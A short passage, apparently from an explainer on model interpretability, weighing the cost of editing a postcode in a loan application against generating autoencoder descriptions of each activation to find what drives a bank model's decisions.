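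Changing the postcode in the application itself takes less computation and shows more clearly whether the postcode matters. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 400-token application would take about 200,000 tokens. The descriptions are most worth the extra computation when the bank doesn't know which change to try, because they may point to a cause nobody suspected.
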